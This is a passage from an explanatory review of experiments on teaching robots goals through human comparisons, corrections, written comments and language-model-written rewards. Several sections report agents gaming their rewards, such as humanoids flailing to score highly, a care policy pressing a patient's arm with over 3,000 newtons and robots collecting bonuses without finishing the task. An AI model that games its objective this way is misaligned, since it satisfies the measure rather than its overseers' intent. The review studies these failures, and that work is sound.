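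In their benchmark tests, Luu and colleagues took the ten labels from a simulated teacher that answers from the true reward. Most research on preferences in robotics also uses a known reward function instead of real people, because of the cost, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). Some methods can also work without human labels. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that can generate preferences from the agent's own estimates of how good each action is. On six control tasks, it matched or beat a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. *SPLC* (2026), a method for robots that move through crowds, generates its labels from preset criteria. Someone had to write those criteria, so results like these can't show that comparisons avoid the difficulties of writing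 a reward.

Other researchers try to make their simulated teachers more realistic. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds five kinds of labelling fault, such as skipped questions and short-sighted judgements, which change 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, start from human labels and corrupt some of them. They cite estimates that people mislabel 5 to 38 per cent of pairs and that labellers disagree roughly a quarter of the time.

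The method puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, and learns what distinguishes the sets instead of trying to explain each answer. It then rewards the agent for resembling the preferred set. A few clips in the wrong set change the overall difference between the sets very little. Performance stayed stable with up to 20 per cent of labels corrupted, while the performance of some competing methods fell by as much as 73 per cent on individual datasets. With 40 per cent corrupted, every method performed worse.

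Real people can also teach a task with very few comparisons if it is narrow enough. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants each made six comparisons per task, and the researchers ran the resulting reward functions on physical robots. Six choices between two options can distinguish at most 64 reward functions, so a method like this has to assume a lot about the reward in advance. This approach could not have taught the backflip, because the network that learned it started with no information about what a flip was.

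### Comparing groups

People can also produce more labels in the same time if they judge several clips at once. For *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues built an interface that arranges clips in a circular chart with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups, moves any clips that don't belong and marks the better group.

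The program turns this judgement into pairs. If one group has five clips and the other has eight, it draws eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. It could draw all 40 possible pairs, but agents trained on all of them often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison on the hopping robot, with 21 minutes of feedback for each. They produced 86.7 per cent more preferences with groups. Measured against the true reward, 10.8 per cent of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent of those from ordinary pairs.

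The 86.7 per cent figure is based on the pairs that the program generated. Eight pairs from one judgement carry less information than eight separate judgements, because they all repeat the same opinion. How well the robots learned matters more. Their average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and groups produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance with so few people. Participants also found the group interface harder to use.

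The paper's other headline figure, a 69.34 per cent improvement in the final reward, comes from simulated users. The simulated user of the full interface chose which groups to compare by looking at their true rewards, which a person can't do. When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, the full interface's advantage over comparing ordinary pairs was no longer statistically significant.

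In further demonstrations, the researchers who built the system used the interface to teach behaviours that had no reward function, as they had with the first backflip. One robot learned to do the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes, and Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes.

### What people compare

Methods that fit the Bradley–Terry formula to people's choices between clips usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip, called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these choices depend more on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available.

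Let Σ be the sum of the rewards in a clip. The partial-return model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ_A − Σ_B)))

For the regret model, let V(*s*) be the best return anyone could get from state *s* onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − (Σ + V(end))

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret_B − regret_A)))

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In clip A the robot walks towards the goal, and in clip B it walks away:

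| | Clip A (towards) | Clip B (away) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best return from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The regret model gives clip A a 98 per cent chance, which is surely closer to how most people would choose.

The two models can even rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In one clip, a car that was safe speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car already heading for the wall swerves and escapes with a scrape. If, for illustration, a scrape loses 5 points and a crash loses 50, the partial returns are 0 for the first clip and −5 for the second, so the partial-return model ranks the first higher. The regret model ranks the second higher, because the first driver turned a safe position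 into a certain crash, a regret of 50, while the second did as well as possible, a regret of 0.

When results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues measure regret by how good each decision was on average. This solves a problem in the vase example, where an owner who never makes a mistake and judges only outcomes gives the same answers whether a broken vase loses 30 points or 50. If she judges decisions instead, she prefers the direct route when the loss is 30, but when it is 50 she prefers the wide route even to a lucky clean run by the direct one. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind always determine the best policies, even when runs can differ in length.

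They then tested both models on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

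The regret model predicted people's answers better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted them well. On answers held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Converted into probabilities, this means the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer about a 57 per cent chance, compared with 54 per cent for the partial-return model and 50 per cent for guessing.

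The difference mattered more for the van's behaviour. When the researchers trained on roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With several hundred answers or more, both models did well. The comparison somewhat favours partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, partial return led to worse driving than choosing every move at random.

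These results come from one small grid whose rewards the participants had just learned. The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. It is also harder to use, because the learner needs the best possible return under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated these returns with a collection of ready-made policies.

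People's comparisons may also depend on the instructions they receive. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari contractors to judge only what happens in the clip and not to worry about how the agent got there, which pushes people towards judging by partial return. Even so, the contractors in Enduro rewarded progress towards passing a car before the agent had passed any. A team that repeats a feedback experiment with differently worded instructions could therefore get different answers from people who want the same thing.

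### Steering by choosing between runs

The backflip, the splits and the level driving suggest that comparisons can convey goals that people recognise easily but would struggle to write as a formula. Comparisons are a less direct way to ask for a particular change. Suppose the delivery robot passes the vase at 10 centimetres and its owner wants 50. If the clips she sees all show clearances between 8 and 15 centimetres, she can choose 15, but she can't ask for 50 until the robot happens to try something wider. If the wider run is also slower, choosing it counts in favour of slowness too.

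The clips people see therefore affect how they can steer the agent. Kompatscher and colleagues describe a robot that is supposed to walk but at first mostly falls over. If people only rank standing above lying on the floor, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still. Exploration before the first question and an interface that lets people choose the clips both make such pairs easier to find.

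Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons, since a choice between two runs shows which one was better but not what the agent should change. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares types of feedback by how much of people's time they take. After 20 minutes, all the methods that used comparisons performed considerably better than one that used occasional labels, but plain comparisons had no obvious effect on the trained agent's safety. After 40 minutes, only the method that added justifications stood out on safety.

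## Experiments on learning from directional corrections

If none of the runs a robot's owner has seen takes a wide enough route, she can say "wider". An algorithm can act on that correction at the robot's next step, without first fitting a reward model to hundreds of answers.

A correction may also carry more information than a comparison. In a game that Jin and colleagues built, people pressed one of four keys at one of about 50 moments. That allows up to 200 different corrections, so each can carry up to about 7.6 bits, while a comparison carries at most one. People don't time key presses that precisely, so the real advantage is smaller.

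### Ruling out half the possibilities

Jin and colleagues use corrections to learn the weights of a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. At the start, the true weights could lie anywhere within a range for each feature. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It guesses weights near the middle of the region that is still possible. (The exact point is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside.)
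2. The robot plans the best motion for those weights and carries it out, while a person watches and corrects it.
3. The algorithm works out which weights would make a push in that direction an improvement, and discards all the others.

The boundary between the weights the method keeps and those it discards always passes through the current guess. The robot's motion is already the best one for the guessed weights, so no small push would lower the cost under those weights. If a push does lower the cost under the true weights, they must lie on one particular side of the boundary.

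Suppose the only unknown is the weight on closeness to the vase. It lies between 0 and 8, and a higher weight gives a wider route. The robot tries 4 and the owner says "wider", which rules out everything below 4. The robot tries 6 and she says "closer", which rules out everything above 6, so the robot tries 5. Each correction halves the range, so ten of them leave

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

of it, an interval less than 0.01 wide. This is an ideal case. By the tenth correction the guess is already within 0.008 of the true weight, and hardly anyone could see whether such a route is slightly too wide or slightly too narrow.

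The guarantee is weaker when there are several weights. With *r* of them, the volume of the remaining region after *k* corrections is at most

(1 − 1/*r*)ᵏ × the starting volume

The formula doesn't apply to a single weight, where it would leave none of the region. With five weights, ten corrections could leave 11 per cent of the region, and with seven, 21 per cent. Even when the remaining region is small, one weight can be poorly constrained. If all ten corrections concern clearance, the algorithm learns the weight on clearance precisely but learns nothing new about the weight on speed.

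The algorithm also relies on every correction pointing towards an improvement. If the true weight is 5 and the owner mistakenly says "closer" at 4, the algorithm permanently discards every weight above 4. Jin and colleagues relax this requirement by averaging several corrections before each update, so that only the average has to point the right way. Averaging doesn't help if the owner changes her mind about the goal. If she pushes the robot to the left of the vase in one run and to the right in the next, no single goal fits both pushes, and the method may fail.

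### Seventeen people and two games

Jin and colleagues tested the method with 17 volunteers from an engineering college. In one simulated game, a robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) had to fly through a gate and land. The algorithm had no information about the obstacle or the gate, so it could account for them only through the volunteers' corrections.

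Each person played five rounds of each game with this method and five with another method that also uses the size of a correction. A round failed if the person used up the allowed corrections, which were 20 in the arm game and 15 in the quadrotor game.

| | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: rounds that succeeded | 98% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per success | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor: rounds that succeeded | 94% | 82% |
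| Quadrotor: corrections per success | 3.3 | 12.2 |

The reduction in the number of corrections is large and consistent, but the difference in success rates is less certain. The reported significance tests treat the two sets of results as if they came from different people.

The rival method inferred the size of a correction from how long the person held down the key, which is an awkward way to express an amount. But it was also sensitive to correction size in simulations without a keyboard. Corrections of size 0.00125 made it overshoot once the motion was nearly right, and corrections of size 0.0008 made it learn slowly.

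In a published round of the arm game, the arm cleared the obstacle after three corrections. The participant's first key press moved one weight, which could lie between −3 and 3, from 0 to −1.5, the middle of the lower half of its range. The second moved it to about −2, and the third mainly changed another weight. Two of the five weights were still at their starting values. The learned cost function produced a path that worked for this obstacle, but it might not suit one somewhere else.

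The researchers noticed that different participants solved the games with different corrections, so a second group could match the success rate without arriving at the same cost function. Participants didn't have to teach the destination through their corrections, because the researchers had written that part of the cost function by hand.

Finally, a volunteer taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate. The first flight passed to one side of the gate and the second was too low. On the third, the volunteer corrected the quadrotor just before an emergency stop prevented a collision, and the fourth succeeded. The volunteer had already practised in the simulator, and the test was done only once. None of the experiments had people compare runs or write a reward.

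### Two methods called COACH

Two unrelated methods share the name COACH, and only one uses directional corrections. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed the other, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, for people who say "good" or "bad" (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*).

The first experiment tested whether people's feedback depends on what the learner already does. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. The dog behaved badly, fairly well or very well in its first two attempts, but always took the same fairly good route in the third. On average, people rewarded the first step of that route if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step's average score was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been fairly good, and −10.8 when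 it had been very good.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value under the current policy

Suppose the direct route past the vase is worth 1 point, a slightly wider one 2 and the widest 3. If the robot always takes the direct route, the middle route has an advantage of 1 and deserves praise. Once the robot always takes the widest route, the middle one has an advantage of −1. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

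change in θ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

where *f* is the feedback, α sets the size of the step, π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of the action, and ∇π is the direction in θ that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The person never specifies a better action, but because the verdict is relative to current behaviour, it still shows the learner which way to move.

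Reaction time makes it harder to match feedback to actions. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so 6 to 24 more actions would pass before the feedback arrived. The algorithm assigns feedback to the action six steps back and gives smaller shares to earlier ones. For ordinary feedback, the share halves about every 0.45 seconds further back.

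One of the researchers used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following a ball or keeping away from it, each in less than two minutes. TAMER, the older method that treats feedback as independent of the current policy, learned only the three simplest and tended to forget what it had learned. In one test of TAMER, many quick rewards taught the robot to stay still near the ball. A single later reward for staying still made it drive forward, because the smaller total lowered TAMER's estimate of the action's value. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. However, the trainer knew the algorithm well, and the results describe what the robot did without giving success rates.

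The directional method is COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to neural networks under the name D-COACH. (The similarly named Deep COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method based on "good" and "bad".) When a person corrects an action *a*, D-COACH creates a target

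target = *a* + *h* × *e*

where *h* is +1 for more, −1 for less and 0 for no correction, and *e* is a fixed step size. If the robot drives at 0.6 metres a second, the owner says "slower" and *e* is 0.1, the target is 0.5. The network immediately trains towards that speed for that situation. There is no reward function at all, but someone still has to choose *e*.

The original directional method used a model of the person's past feedback to adjust the effect of new corrections. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes how D-COACH instead stores past corrections and keeps training on samples of them. The robot learns more from each correction this way, but old targets can become outdated. If later corrections have slowed the robot to 0.4, training on the first correction again pulls it back towards 0.5. D-COACH limits this problem by keeping only the latest 200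 or 1,000 corrections, depending on the task.

In tests with a simulated teacher, storing and replaying corrections greatly improved learning. Agents that replayed corrections that were wrong 20 per cent of the time learned more than agents that received perfect corrections and used each only once. So D-COACH can tolerate some wrong directions, at least when they occur at random. But if a person consistently misunderstood the task, replay would reinforce the misunderstanding.

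### Corrections and a written reward

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also compared D-COACH with agents that learned from a written reward, and found that the D-COACH agents improved much faster. Ten people with about five minutes' practice taught the D-COACH agents to balance a pole and to drive a simulated racing car. The other agents learned from each task's built-in reward using DDPG, a standard algorithm. The researchers used the same reward to measure both groups, although D-COACH never learned from it.

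This comparison is direct, but only for learning speed. The human teachers already knew what good driving looked like, while DDPG had to discover it, which the researchers note can take millions of steps. After an experienced teacher corrected a car for about 75 minutes, its average score was 903, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The best published method that learned from the written reward scored 906, so corrections reduced the practice needed but did not produce a better driver.

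Some of the driving knowledge was built into the controls. For human teachers, "left" meant steering left and accelerating less, and "forward" meant accelerating more and braking less. The researchers had found that these combinations helped. Another team would have to copy them to repeat the result, just as it would have to copy the weights of a written reward.

One teacher trained a real Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to follow a track and then to stay in the right-hand lane. A written reward could have required extra sensors to measure the robot's position, which the teacher could see. The researchers say that learning from a reward would also have taken longer, but they didn't try it on the robot. They also didn't ask a second group of people to spend 75 minutes improving a reward function, which would have shown whether people's time is better spent on that or on giving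 corrections.

### Learning to predict the corrections

With D-COACH, the person has to keep supplying new directions. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a separate network to predict what the person would say, and then apply its advice repeatedly:

new action = current action + predicted correction

Suppose a robot is about to walk 50 degrees to the right of the best heading, and each correction is 20 degrees. Two predicted corrections bring it to within 10 degrees of the best heading. The network's suggestions should shrink near that heading, where its training labels change from "left" to "right". The algorithm stops when a correction is small enough or after a set number of steps.

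The researchers used these predictions to guide a learning agent towards useful experience in a billiards game and in a navigation task for a four-legged robot. Both tasks had a simple written reward that the agent rarely received. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 directional labels cut the training needed by about a third. An approach based on "good" or "bad" labels needed five times as many labels for the same gain. In navigation, 350 to 500 directional labels were enough, while the good-or-bad approach needed almost ten times as many.

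In the navigation task, the researchers counted a heading as good if it was within 20 degrees of the correct one. A random heading is that close only one time in nine, so "bad" is the usual label, and it rules out just 40 of the 360 degrees, while "further left" rules out half the circle. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether a directional correction works better than a good-or-bad label on a single action, but it doesn't cover choices between whole runs. The labels also came from simulated teachers that always had access to the correct direction.

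In navigation, a handwritten rule for heading to the goal performed about as well as guidance from full demonstrations, which needed only 50 to 100 labels. In billiards, the directional labels outperformed a handwritten rule for aiming at the closest ball.

Schiavi and colleagues then used corrections to change a trained robot's behaviour, which is a clearer test of steerability. The robot originally passed obstacles on the left and on the right equally often. With about 500 labels that favoured one side, it passed on that side 96 per cent of the time. Its success rate at reaching the goal didn't fall (83 per cent, compared with 80 per cent before).

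Larger changes were harder to correct. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 labels raised it only to 82. In a building with doorways and narrow corridors, the robot succeeded 68 per cent of the time without corrections. Its success rate fell to 65 per cent when the network could turn it by up to 60 degrees, and to 61 per cent when the network could turn it by any angle, which also raised the collision rate from 4 to 21 per cent. A route planner with the same freedom to turn reached 93 per cent, so better headings existed that the network hadn't learned from the labels.

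In billiards, after small changes such as a tilted table, corrections restored most of the lost performance about ten times faster than further training on the written reward. The further training eventually restored all of it, but corrections never did because the researchers had capped their size to keep the method stable.

Applying a local correction elsewhere is difficult for other systems too. Zhang and Dragan (2019), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, point out that a person typically changes one point along a robot's path, and the robot has to work out what this implies for the rest. A push can also change more than the person intended. If the owner moves a robot arm away from the vase and accidentally tilts the cup it is holding, the robot could infer that she wants the cup tilted. *Physical interaction as communication* describes a method that reduces such unintended learning.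 In user studies with a robot arm, learning from physical corrections improved task performance and people's satisfaction.

In CueLearner's final test, the researchers gave the labels themselves. They chose between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", and produced 500 labels in less than 40 minutes. The policy trained with these labels guided a real four-legged robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. The researchers didn't report a success rate for the real robot.

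### Comments in words

People often want to say more than "left" or "slower". In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) let people write comments and used a large language model to turn each comment into a list of good and bad states. For example, if someone wrote "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock", the language model could mark the first two positions and the square above the clock as good. A reward model then learned from these labels.

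The researchers recruited 26 people for a grid game in which an agent had to follow a particular ten-step path. The people could see the path and the agent couldn't. Each agent received feedback four times, and there were about 50 trials of each kind of feedback. These are the shares of agents that ended up following the path exactly:

| Feedback | Exact path |
|---|---|
| Written comments, with instructions on how to comment | 25.5% |
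| Written comments, without instructions | 0% |
| Choices between two runs | 0% |
| True reward for each state visited | 25.0% |
| True reward for the run as a whole | 0% |

Comments with instructions also led to significantly smaller errors than comparisons of two runs did. But four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 cases, which is far too few to identify a path. The experiment also gave each method the same number of answers, even though writing a comment takes longer than choosing between two runs.

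After a single comment, the agents were closer to the path than agents given the true reward. The reward could score only the squares an agent had visited, while a person could name a good square the agent had never reached. After four rounds, the true reward led to smaller errors. The early advantage thus came from better exploration, which a designer could also improve without human comments.

The instructions told people not to compare the current run with earlier ones, not to mention the path or the goal, and to describe places, such as "to the left of the couch", instead of giving directions, such as "turn right later". The best results therefore came from a restricted kind of comment that excluded many ordinary directional corrections. A team that repeated the experiment without these instructions might conclude that comments don't work.

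Reproducing the rewards would also require the same language model. Replacing GPT-4o with two newer models reduced the errors by 23 and 30 per cent, which means that the same human comments can produce different rewards depending on the model.

Two further experiments used ten comments. For a simulated arm that had to reach a target, the comments raised the reward by 40 per cent and worked better than ten comparisons, though not as well as the true reward. Ten comparisons is very few for such a task, given that Christiano and colleagues collected 700 for most of their robots.

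In the other experiment, an agent had to form an orange X on one face of a Rubik's Cube. Ten comments were enough for the agent to succeed, while ten comparisons brought no meaningful improvement. With a written reward of 2 points per correct square, the agent got stuck with three of the five squares right. The commenters could respond to the problem, for instance by pointing out that the top right corner should be orange. The written reward stayed the same, although an engineer who saw the agent get stuck would probably have changed it.

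### Taking over too late

An intervention gives the robot more than a direction, because the person demonstrates what to do. But it also has to come at the right time. If the owner grabs the delivery robot when it is five centimetres from the vase, the robot learns how to escape from that position but not how to avoid getting there.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measures how much such delays hurt learning, using a simulated humanoid robot. A program took over when the robot's accumulated errors reached a threshold, and the robot learned by copying the program's actions. With equal amounts of data, the average return was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

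Delays also occurred without prompting when people supervised simulated cars, because some didn't react in time and others waited to see whether the car would recover. To make use of late takeovers, the researchers had people rate each takeover from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). Their method assumes that a stretch of driving that led to a takeover was worse than one that didn't, provided that the person was at least as tolerant of errors during the first stretch. It then learns a cost function from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each takeover provides a set of comparisons as well as actions to copy.

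The researchers compared this with asking people to choose between pairs of clips, using at least as many choices as there had been takeovers. These are the shares of runs that ended in a crash or another serious driving error:

| Simulated road | Takeovers with delay ratings | Added comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 83% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 32% |
| Intersection | 40% | 46% |

The large difference on the highway is encouraging, but it doesn't show that takeovers are better than comparisons on their own. Both methods also copied the actions from the takeovers, so the test compares what each method added to that copying. The first method also had the delay ratings and learned from extra runs that nobody had supervised. Without those runs, its failure rate on the highway was 50 per cent. At the intersection, the two methods completed the task about equally often.

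People supervised only the cars. The humanoid was too difficult for them to control, so the program supervised it instead. Directional corrections have a similar limit, because someone watching a robot attempt a backflip may see that one attempt is better than another without knowing which joint should move differently.

Corrections also require a person's attention at particular moments. The highway experiment used about 2,200 takeovers, and a person had to be watching for each one. People could give the delay ratings and compare recorded clips after the drive.

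## Experiments that revise a written reward with feedback

Language models can now do much of the trial and error that goes into writing a reward function. Eureka, a program from 2023, introduced the loop that most later systems follow:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each one.
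3. The program scores every agent with the task metric and keeps the reward whose agent did best.
4. The language model receives that reward, with figures on how each of its terms changed during training, and writes a new batch of revised versions.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. After a million training steps on each, the best agent succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. Someone who asked for only one reward function could have got any of the eight.

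A person still has to write the task metric for Eureka. This is easy when the task is pressing a button, but for a goal such as driving considerately, it can be as hard as writing the reward.

### Six methods with the same budget

Researchers had published many variations on this loop, each tested with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a program that implements 14 published methods so that they can be compared fairly. Methods that share a step also share the code for it.

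One comparison tested six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks from four collections. Five of the methods wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 agents. The sixth, CARD, writes one reward per round and used about a tenth as much training on 15 of the tasks. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the collections. No other method consistently beat the rest. REvolve normally relies on people to compare videos of the agents, but this comparison used the benchmark's own scores instead, so it involved no human feedback.

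The researchers also tested 30 design choices by adding them to three of the methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- scoring each agent at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking agents by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Even if none of the 30 had any effect, one or two would probably have looked different from zero by chance, so some of the four may be false positives. The researchers then added a few simple choices to an existing method. The two resulting methods ranked first and second overall, including on tasks not used to develop them.

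In another test, Eureka wrote 16 rewards either all at once or over several rounds with feedback in between. The choice made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but writing all 16 at once gave the worst results on the other three. Much of the benefit may therefore come from trying many rewards and keeping the best, rather than from revising them.

The revised rewards didn't get closer to the benchmarks' handwritten ones, either. The researchers measured the distance between rewards with a measure that ignores potential-based bonuses. Over five rounds on the arm tasks, the distance grew significantly in 10 of 40 combinations of method and task and shrank in only one. Rewards closer to the benchmark's own didn't produce better agents. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward depends on the learner. Each collection of tasks used a single learning algorithm,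 so the results can't show whether the winning rewards would work with another.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had trained each agent. They judged whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

The results show that agents can score well on a written reward without behaving as intended. The benchmark's handwritten reward for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl combines posture, forward speed and low effort. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75 per cent of the reward that counts as success, but the raters found all nine unnatural because the humanoids flailed their limbs. To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the researchers scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and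 the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained agents. The fault therefore lies in the handwritten reward, and optimizing it better wouldn't help.

An odd gait may not matter to someone who only wants the robot to cross the room, but a policy for scratching a patient's itch had a more serious fault. It scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

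A person watching the video can't see that force. The raters' completion scores correlated with the benchmark's at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks such as feeding or scratching a patient, and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. On the patient-care tasks, raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did and often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient, so training on their judgements could reward near misses. On the humanoid tasks, they gave lower scores than the benchmark did because they could see that the robot wasn't really walking.

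The raters agreed more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54), but they shared only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, so the difference could be due to chance. The correlations measure only how similarly the raters ordered the clips. They gave exactly the same score to 42 per cent of the clips for completion and 53 per cent for naturalness. When a rater unknowingly saw a clip twice, the two scores matched 84 per cent of the time for completion and 62 per cent for naturalness. If this pattern holds, a second team will find it harder to reproduce feedback about natural movement than feedback about finished tasks. Both raters had worked on the study, so people with less shared background might disagree more.

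Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, give another example of an agent succeeding in the wrong way. The instruction was to push a package to a target, but Eureka produced a humanoid that threw it there. The success rate and the figures for each reward term didn't reveal the difference. Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into smaller steps and has a language model score video of the agent on each step and explain the score. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. On 12 tabletop tasks, both systems did substantially better than the benchmark's handwritten rewards.

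The evidence that RDA follows instructions better is weak because the scores come from another language model. The BIRD study gives some reason for caution about such judges, since its model judge was least accurate on the best agents. Its ratings of those agents differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

### One comment per round

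People can also guide reward design without judging every agent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rewards for training an agent to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards, and a filter based on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient kept five. The five remaining rewards each trained one agent, and a second model compared the agents in pairs to choose the best. A researcher then watched that agent and wrote a comment, which was added to the next prompt. A search trained 20 agents but needed at most four human comments.

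They compared this with two simpler versions, running each version ten times. The benchmark was GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players. Experts had refined its reward over a long period. The limits on collisions and time off the track were the worst figures from five GT Sophy agents.

| | Five agents per round, human comments | One agent per round, human comments | Five agents per round, model comments |
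|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final agents that beat GT Sophy's average place | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments seem to have done more than the wider search to keep the cars within the rules. The difference between ten and three is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference between ten and eight is not. A few comments could replace much of the expert tuning, though most of the resulting agents still finished behind GT Sophy. All the comments came from one person who knew the project, so it's unclear from the results whether another person's comments would work as well.

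Ten people familiar with the game checked the second model's choices. They agreed with each other on 79 per cent of pairs and with the model on 74 per cent. The model had data on the cars' movements as well as video. With video alone, its agreement with people fell to 63 per cent, although the people had also judged from video. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than guessing and each search collected at most 40.

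Ma and colleagues also asked for a car that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible. A single search for each produced behaviour that satisfied the people who watched. Each one-sentence request changed the driving a lot, but the researchers didn't measure how well the cars drove.

### Common faults in rewards written by language models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what goes wrong when a language model writes a reward in one attempt. Two faults kept recurring. The model misunderstood the simulator's interface, so a bonus might never apply when it should. The other fault was "reward flooding", in which bonuses build up even though the agent doesn't finish the task.

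Reward flooding kept the delivery robot standing at the door. Giving a bonus only once, for instance when an agent picks up a key, removes the reason to wait. Wang and colleagues also found a rarer fault, in which the bonuses are too weak to guide the agent.

Their program looks for these faults after a short training run. For instance, it warns of flooding if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent. The language model then gets the warning and its code, and can revise the reward up to three times. On a task with a key and a door, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without shaping and 97.6 per cent with the revised rewards. On a harder task, success rose from 31.2 per cent with a single attempt to 86.7 per cent with revision.

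A stricter test weakens the case for revision. Wang and colleagues gave the model the full interface description and a list of common faults before its first attempt. They compared first attempts with revised rewards for three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. An approach that tried four rewards with the same number of training runs also performed about as well as revision. Better initial instructions or more attempts might therefore explain much of the improvement.

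On the key-and-door task, an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success came from which reward the language model wrote (plausible range 66 to 100 per cent). Running the same prompt again could therefore produce a very different agent, but retraining on the same reward code should give nearly the same result. Wang and colleagues released the generated code, so others can repeat the training without generating new rewards.

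### The written reward as evidence

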